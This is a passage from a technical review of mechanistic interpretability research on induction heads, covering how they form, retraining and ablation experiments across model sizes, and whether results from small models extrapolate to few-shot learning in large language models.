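| What it copies | The token A | The position number 2 |
| How the second head finds B | It looks for a key containing A | It looks for the next position, 3 |
| Type of composition | K-composition | Q-composition |

The position-based method needs position numbers in the residual stream but not a previous-token head. Smeared keys would not obviously help it, because its second head searches for a position rather than for the previous token.

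The knockout suggested earlier, in which the second layer builds its keys from the original input vectors, would therefore be incomplete in a model like GPT-2. In such a model, those vectors contain position numbers, so the position-based method could still work. To test whether induction depends on either kind of composition, an experimenter would have to block both methods at once, for example by also preventing the second layer's queries from using the first layer's output.

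Musat and colleagues' two-layer model learned the previous-token method, although the operations they use to describe their models can also express the position-based method. One possible reason is that a head matching the final A to an earlier A also matches the final A to itself, which divides its attention. This result comes from one architecture trained on an artificial task, so it does not show which method is easier to learn from ordinary text.

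The prefix-matching score cannot distinguish the two methods, because with both the second head attends to the token that followed the earlier A. Researchers could tell them apart in a trained model by corrupting what the second head receives from earlier heads. If the model uses position numbers, corrupting the queries should do more harm than corrupting the keys.

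## What the experiments share, and what they say about large models

The retraining experiments altered different parts of the transformer. They vary widely in model size and in how well they rule out other explanations.

| Change | Kept the same | Result | Control for specificity | Repeats | Largest altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second attention layer removed (Olsson and colleagues) | Width, heads per layer, training text | No induction heads, little in-context learning | Early abilities unaffected in a similar comparison by Hoogland and colleagues | Four one-layer models, one run each | 1 layer |
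| Smeared keys added (Olsson and colleagues) | Layers, width, heads, training text | Phase change with one layer, and an earlier one with two | None | One run each | 2 layers |
| Parts of the circuit clamped (Singh and colleagues) | Network and task | No phase change when only matching or only copying is left to learn | More characters delay matching, more labels delay copying | Five sets of initial weights | 2 layers |
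| Keys and values shifted (Xu and colleagues) | Architecture and training | Induction in one layer, lower loss in large models | No effect on memorisation | Five pairs with 1.5 billion parameters | 19 billion parameters |
| Convolution on keys (Okpekpe and Orvieto) | Single attention layer and task | Recall rises from 2% to 99% | No gain from a convolution on queries | Six widths for the ordinary model | 1 layer |
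| Canon layers added (Allen-Zhu) | Data and depth, but not position encoding | Higher benchmark scores | No gain in Mamba2, which already mixes nearby tokens | Two learning rates per model | 8 billion parameters |
| Attention made uniform (Zhong and colleagues; Hampton and colleagues) | Task and depth | Perfect modular addition by another algorithm, and faster learning | None | 10 runs per setting in the timing test | 1 layer |
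| Copying head added (Godey and Artzi) | Rest of the network and data | 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15 | None for the number of heads | Several models | 1.7 billion parameters |

The best-controlled experiments used small models on artificial tasks. In the experiments that changed an attention route, used ordinary text and tracked induction heads as they formed, the altered models had at most two layers. In models above a billion parameters, researchers mostly measured loss and benchmark scores. Şahin and colleagues tracked induction heads in models with a billion parameters, with repeated runs and a good control, but they changed the reward for copying rather than an attention route.

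The effect of removing a route depended on what remained. One-layer models never formed induction heads, whereas models without content-dependent attention learned modular addition another way. Large models have many routes left after any single removal, so they are more likely to compensate.

### Four conclusions and what each one assumes

The most modest conclusion is that a previous-token route is enough to give a small model much more in-context learning, provided the rest of the model can use the route. The one-layer model with smeared keys supports this directly. This assumes only that the model used the route mainly for induction, and not for something else, such as finding names by the "Mr" in front of them.

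The claim that the availability of this route determines when the phase change happens is stronger, because it assumes that the previous-token head is the bottleneck in ordinary training. Matching or copying could be just as slow to learn. The clamping experiments suggest that the parts delay each other, so the route affects the timing in small models, but other things do too.

The claim that large models learn the same circuit assumes that heads which behave alike also work alike. The prefix-matching score cannot confirm this, because the position-based method would also score highly. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for connections in the weights instead. If one component writes to the residual stream through a matrix $W$ and another reads from it through $R$, their coupling is

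$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert}$$

which is high when both use the same directions. The strongest couplings between heads included the known induction circuits, although the search did not start from them. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than attention patterns alone, but as Wang points out, it shows which components could communicate rather than which ones do so on real text.

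The strongest claim is that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Even if every large model has the same circuit, the claim holds only if no other mechanism contributes more or takes over later in training. It also depends on the definition of in-context learning, because predicting tokens late in the context and learning a task from examples may rely on different heads.

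### How Olsson and colleagues graded the evidence

Olsson and colleagues proposed this strongest conclusion as a hypothesis, and they graded six arguments for it. These are the grades for the best argument in each case:

| Induction heads contribute | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
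| Most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The strong grades for small models rest mainly on test-time ablations, which Olsson and colleagues did not have for their six full-scale models. A larger model has more heads, and each one takes more compute to test, so they estimate that the total compute grows as $N^{1.33}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Testing a model 1,000 times as large would therefore take about 10,000 times as much compute.

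The main evidence for large models is that induction heads and the in-context learning score appear together. The smeared-key result is only weak evidence here. Over 75% of the final score develops during the phase change, but Olsson and colleagues call it naive to credit all of that to induction heads. The mechanistic evidence is an inference from what these heads do. A head that finds an earlier repetition and copies what followed must help whenever a text repeats itself, but we can infer little from this about its share of the total.

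Olsson and colleagues also found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that did more than copy literally. One had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 and helped translate between English, French and German. Another scored 0.94 and could help label lines of artificial text by their pattern, with about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right kind. If such heads are common, induction could explain much more than repetition. But these were a few chosen examples, and they rated them as evidence only that the idea is plausible.

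Olsson and colleagues extrapolate to large models from the continuity they saw across model sizes. Every model with more than one layer went through the phase change, formed induction heads and reached a similar in-context learning score, and its predictions changed in a similar way. If a different mechanism became dominant at some size, they would expect some sign of it in these measurements, and they found none. They graded this as an argument by analogy.

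One possible answer is that the measurements are too coarse. The in-context learning score is about the same for a two-layer model and a far better model with 13 billion parameters, so it could also stay the same when the mechanism changes.

Olsson and colleagues find it most compelling that other kinds of composition also form during the phase change, as an alternative explanation. Their largest model has 40 layers with 40 heads each, which makes 1,248,000 pairs of heads in different layers, compared with 144 in a two-layer model. If even a tiny fraction of these pairs did something useful besides induction, together they could contribute more to the score than induction heads do. Smeared keys in a one-layer model cannot test this, because such a model has no pairs of heads in different layers.

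### Why a shortcut tells less about a deep model

A deep model can already perform induction without smeared keys, and it has many places to build the circuit. The circuit's two heads could sit in any of 780 pairs of layers in a 40-layer model, compared with one pair in a two-layer model.

If adding a shortcut to a deep model made no difference, the model might already have had enough routes. If performance improved, the shortcut might have helped with something other than induction, as seems to have happened in the large models with KV shifting and Canon layers. Removing the route is also difficult, because an experimenter would have to block it between every pair of layers.

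Depth growing, which means adding layers to a shallow model during training, partly gets around this. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) grew a model from 4 to 36 layers by repeatedly duplicating a block of four layers (*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*). A 4-layer model has 6 pairs of layers and a 36-layer model has 630, so most routes were missing at first. Even so, two heads already had high prefix-matching scores before any layers were added. In the finished model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads were either copies of these two heads or one of the originals.

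The grown model ended with higher prefix-matching scores than an ordinary 36-layer model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Strong induction heads therefore don't need the many extra routes of a deep model. But duplication copies finished heads into new layers, so the experiment doesn't show how an ordinary deep model forms them.

Kapl and colleagues also trained smaller models on a labelling task similar to the one Singh and colleagues used. Averaged over eight runs, a 4-layer model and a model that grew from 4 to 12 layers both learned to use the context sooner than a 12-layer model. More routes evidently did not make learning faster here. Aoyama and colleagues found that model size made no significant difference to timing in language models, so this effect of depth may be specific to the task.

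The large grown model also had a higher in-context learning score, measured between tokens 50 and 500, than the ordinary one, partly because it predicted early tokens worse. It caught up only at around token 1,000, so the higher score does not mean that it predicted token 500 better.

### Switching off heads in finished models

Researchers can rarely retrain a large model with different routes, but they can ablate heads in models that others have released. Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 ablations in their small models. In the attention-only models, induction heads appeared to produce almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The team considered the results merely suggestive for models with MLPs, because an attention head and an MLP can produce an effect together.

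More recently, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, using four families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They showed each model 500 words in random order, repeated the word from the middle of the list, and measured the probability each model gave to the word that had followed it. If all 500 words were equally likely, this probability would be 0.002.

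In a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, the probability fell from 0.043 with one induction head removed to 0.014 with 100 removed. In a similar version of Qwen, it fell from 0.0042 to 0.0002. Removing random heads usually raised the probability, so general damage can't explain the fall. Some other heads may normally suppress this kind of copying.

Llama showed almost no preference for the following word in this test, with or without its induction heads. Yet it could repeat lists of letters after seeing ten examples, and removing induction heads harmed this ability more than removing random heads. Mistral had the highest average induction score of the four families but did not reliably learn the list task. Having induction heads evidently does not determine when or how well a model copies.

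Wang found that induction may also depend on a very small part of the residual stream. Deleting two of its dimensions, chosen using the couplings between heads, removed 82% to 96% of induction ability in six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The similar results across sizes support extrapolating to larger models. Separately, removing one group of strongly connected heads destroyed 94.7% of a model's copying, but the group included other heads along with all five known induction heads.

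### Separate heads for copying tokens and copying meanings

A tiny model trained on random sequences can learn to copy only tokens, whereas a large language model can also copy what a word means, as when it translates a list. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same heads do both.

Some words span several tokens. One model, for example, splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". Feucht and colleagues took each head's output from a prompt where copying would produce such a word and inserted it into a prompt where copying would not. If this made the word's second token more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole word. They used a similar test with random tokens to find heads that copy one token at a time, and the two groups of heads overlapped little.

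They then gave the models a list of ten words to copy or convert, and removed heads from one group at a time. In Llama-2-7B, removing token-copying heads prevented the model from copying nonsense but left translation intact. Removing heads that carry whole words made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words after losing heads from either group. Two other models with 7 to 8 billion parameters behaved similarly, but removing token-copying heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9B.

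After losing 32 token-copying heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a shorter equivalent. The models could therefore still reproduce the meaning without the heads that normally copy the wording.

The induction circuit of tiny models matches token copying in these models well, but it leaves out the route for whole words. This also limits what we can conclude from the translation head that Olsson and colleagues described. That head passed their test for induction on random tokens, but its copying score was only 0.20, and one example cannot show that the heads that copy literally usually do the translating. Feucht and colleagues did see some token-copying heads in OLMo-2-7B become whole-word heads during training, so the two kinds may be related in how they form.

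### Which heads matter for few-shot tasks

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It studies in-context learning in the narrower sense of few-shot learning, where a model works out a task from examples.

To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the task was no longer clear. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The head's score was the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer.

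A simple ablation would be misleading, because function-vector heads also tend to have fairly high induction scores, around the 90th to 95th percentile in most models. Removing many induction heads would therefore remove some function-vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads.

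With this precaution, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads did much more damage, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect. This is direct evidence that induction heads can change in importance with scale even though they remain present.

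The in-context learning score gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered the score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. Kapl and colleagues found that the two measures disagreed in the same way in all three of their main 3-billion-parameter models. The smeared-key experiment used the in-context learning score, so even an exact replication in a large model would provide little evidence about few-shot learning.

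The smallest models don't fit this pattern. Below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head didn't change the in-context learning score much more than removing random heads did. This is surprising because the score depended strongly on induction heads in the small models of Olsson and colleagues. One possible reason is that 2% of the smallest model's 48 heads is a single head, so leaving that head in place could have preserved much of the ability being tested.

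Ablation also can't show whether induction heads were needed earlier in training. In the seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around update 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that later fell. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, and that removing induction heads during training would test this. They also discuss the possibility that the same heads do both jobs, so their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied.

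The Hapax models learned abstractive tasks normally without the usual rise in induction, which is evidence that this first stage is not strictly necessary. However, they kept some induction heads and may have compensated in other ways.

### Adding practice at copying to the training data

Another substitute for changing the architecture is to add training data that should encourage a circuit to form. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary texts with short copying exercises inserted between them. Each exercise consisted of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens.

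At first, each text had a 50% chance of following an exercise, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Other models received the second half in reverse order, or a mixture of both kinds. The control models trained only on ordinary text. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation, and Sabry and Belz averaged results over three runs.

The exercises did not improve in-context learning. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best model with exercises scored 23.9 against the control's 23.6 at 0.5 billion parameters, and 24.3 against 24.2 at 1 billion. On 19 simpler few-shot tasks, the models performed similarly at the two smaller sizes, but the control was clearly better at 1 billion.

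The exercises also did not always strengthen induction heads, despite the paper's summary that they reliably increased induction activity. The two smaller models had induction heads in slightly more layers with exercises than without. At 1 billion parameters, however, 12 of the best heads in each layer of the control had a positive induction score, compared with 6 for the model trained on forward copying, and the control had higher early peaks. A failure to improve few-shot learning at this size therefore cannot show that stronger induction heads are useless.

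Sabry and Belz then removed the highest-scoring induction heads from each layer and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The table gives the change in accuracy on the simpler few-shot tasks, first after removing induction heads and then after removing random ones.

| Training data | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | −22.6%, +17.0% | −14.6%, −4.2% | −19.5%, −4.0% |
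| Forward copying | −4.9%, +7.3% | −10.3%, +3.8% | −14.5%, −2.6% |
| Reversed copying | −5.3%, +5.3% | −8.3%, −1.2% | −12.9%, +0.7% |
| Mixture | −19.2%, 0.0% | −12.5%, 0.0% | −8.7%, −4.0% |

They conclude that the control models rely most on their induction heads, while the exercises create more redundant copies. The first number in each cell supports this at every size. But the random ablations vary a great deal, and in one case they raised accuracy by 17%. At 0.5 billion parameters, subtracting their effect makes the model trained on forward copying the most reliant on induction heads, with a difference of 14.1 percentage points compared with 10.4 for the control. The conclusion is safer at 1 billion, where the control has the largest difference with or without this subtraction.

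Kapl and colleagues also found that models with similar induction scores can differ in how much they rely on induction heads. They trained a "looped" model, which passes its data through the same block of layers twice. Its prefix-matching scores ended close to those of an ordinary model, but removing many induction heads reduced its few-shot performance and in-context learning score more than the ordinary model's.

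The copying exercises are a poor test of when induction heads form during training. Sabry and Belz use "earlier" induction to mean induction in a lower layer of the finished model, not at an earlier stage of training. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted predicts that the control models would form induction heads after about 110 million tokens. That is 4% of training for the smallest model and about 0.5% for the largest, so even if the exercises made induction heads form much sooner, the difference could have disappeared by the end of training.

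The exercises also replaced some ordinary text. On held-out text, the models trained on forward copying had a loss about 0.17 nats higher than the control at 0.13 billion parameters and 0.06 nats higher at 1 billion. Some of their weaker few-shot performance may come from having less useful data to train on. A better control would replace the same amount of text with random tokens that never repeat.

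### What would settle the question of extrapolation

The best argument for extrapolating to large models is that induction seems to rely on the same basic operation at every size tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes induction as more complex in larger models but still based on retrieving tokens by matching repeated sequences. The ablations support this for literal copying, where removing the relevant heads has a large and specific effect in several models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The phase change also looks similar in small and large models.

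However, large models have other heads for the abilities that people most often associate with in-context learning. Function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for few-shot tasks, especially in larger models, and separate heads carry whole words. Neither kind would show up in tiny models trained to copy random tokens. For few-shot learning, this is evidence against extrapolating from the smeared-key result to large models.

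It is less clear what causes the rise in the in-context learning score, and retraining a deep model could help answer this. Researchers could compare an ordinary model of several dozen layers with one that has smeared keys and one that has smeared queries. If induction heads cause most of the rise, smearing the keys should make both the heads and almost the whole rise appear earlier, while smearing the queries should not. If other heads working in sequence contribute most of it, smearing the keys should make only a small part of the rise come early, and the rest should come at the usual time.

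If smeared keys changed nothing, the result would support neither side, since a deep model may not need the shortcut. Researchers would then have to block both the position-based method and previous-token information in the keys of every layer. If the score stayed near that of a one-layer model, this would strongly support induction as the main cause. If it still reached about 0.4 nats without induction heads, they would not be necessary, but ordinary models might still rely on them. Ablating induction heads in the matching ordinary model just after its phase change would help show whether other mechanisms had compensated for the missing heads or the score had never depended on them.
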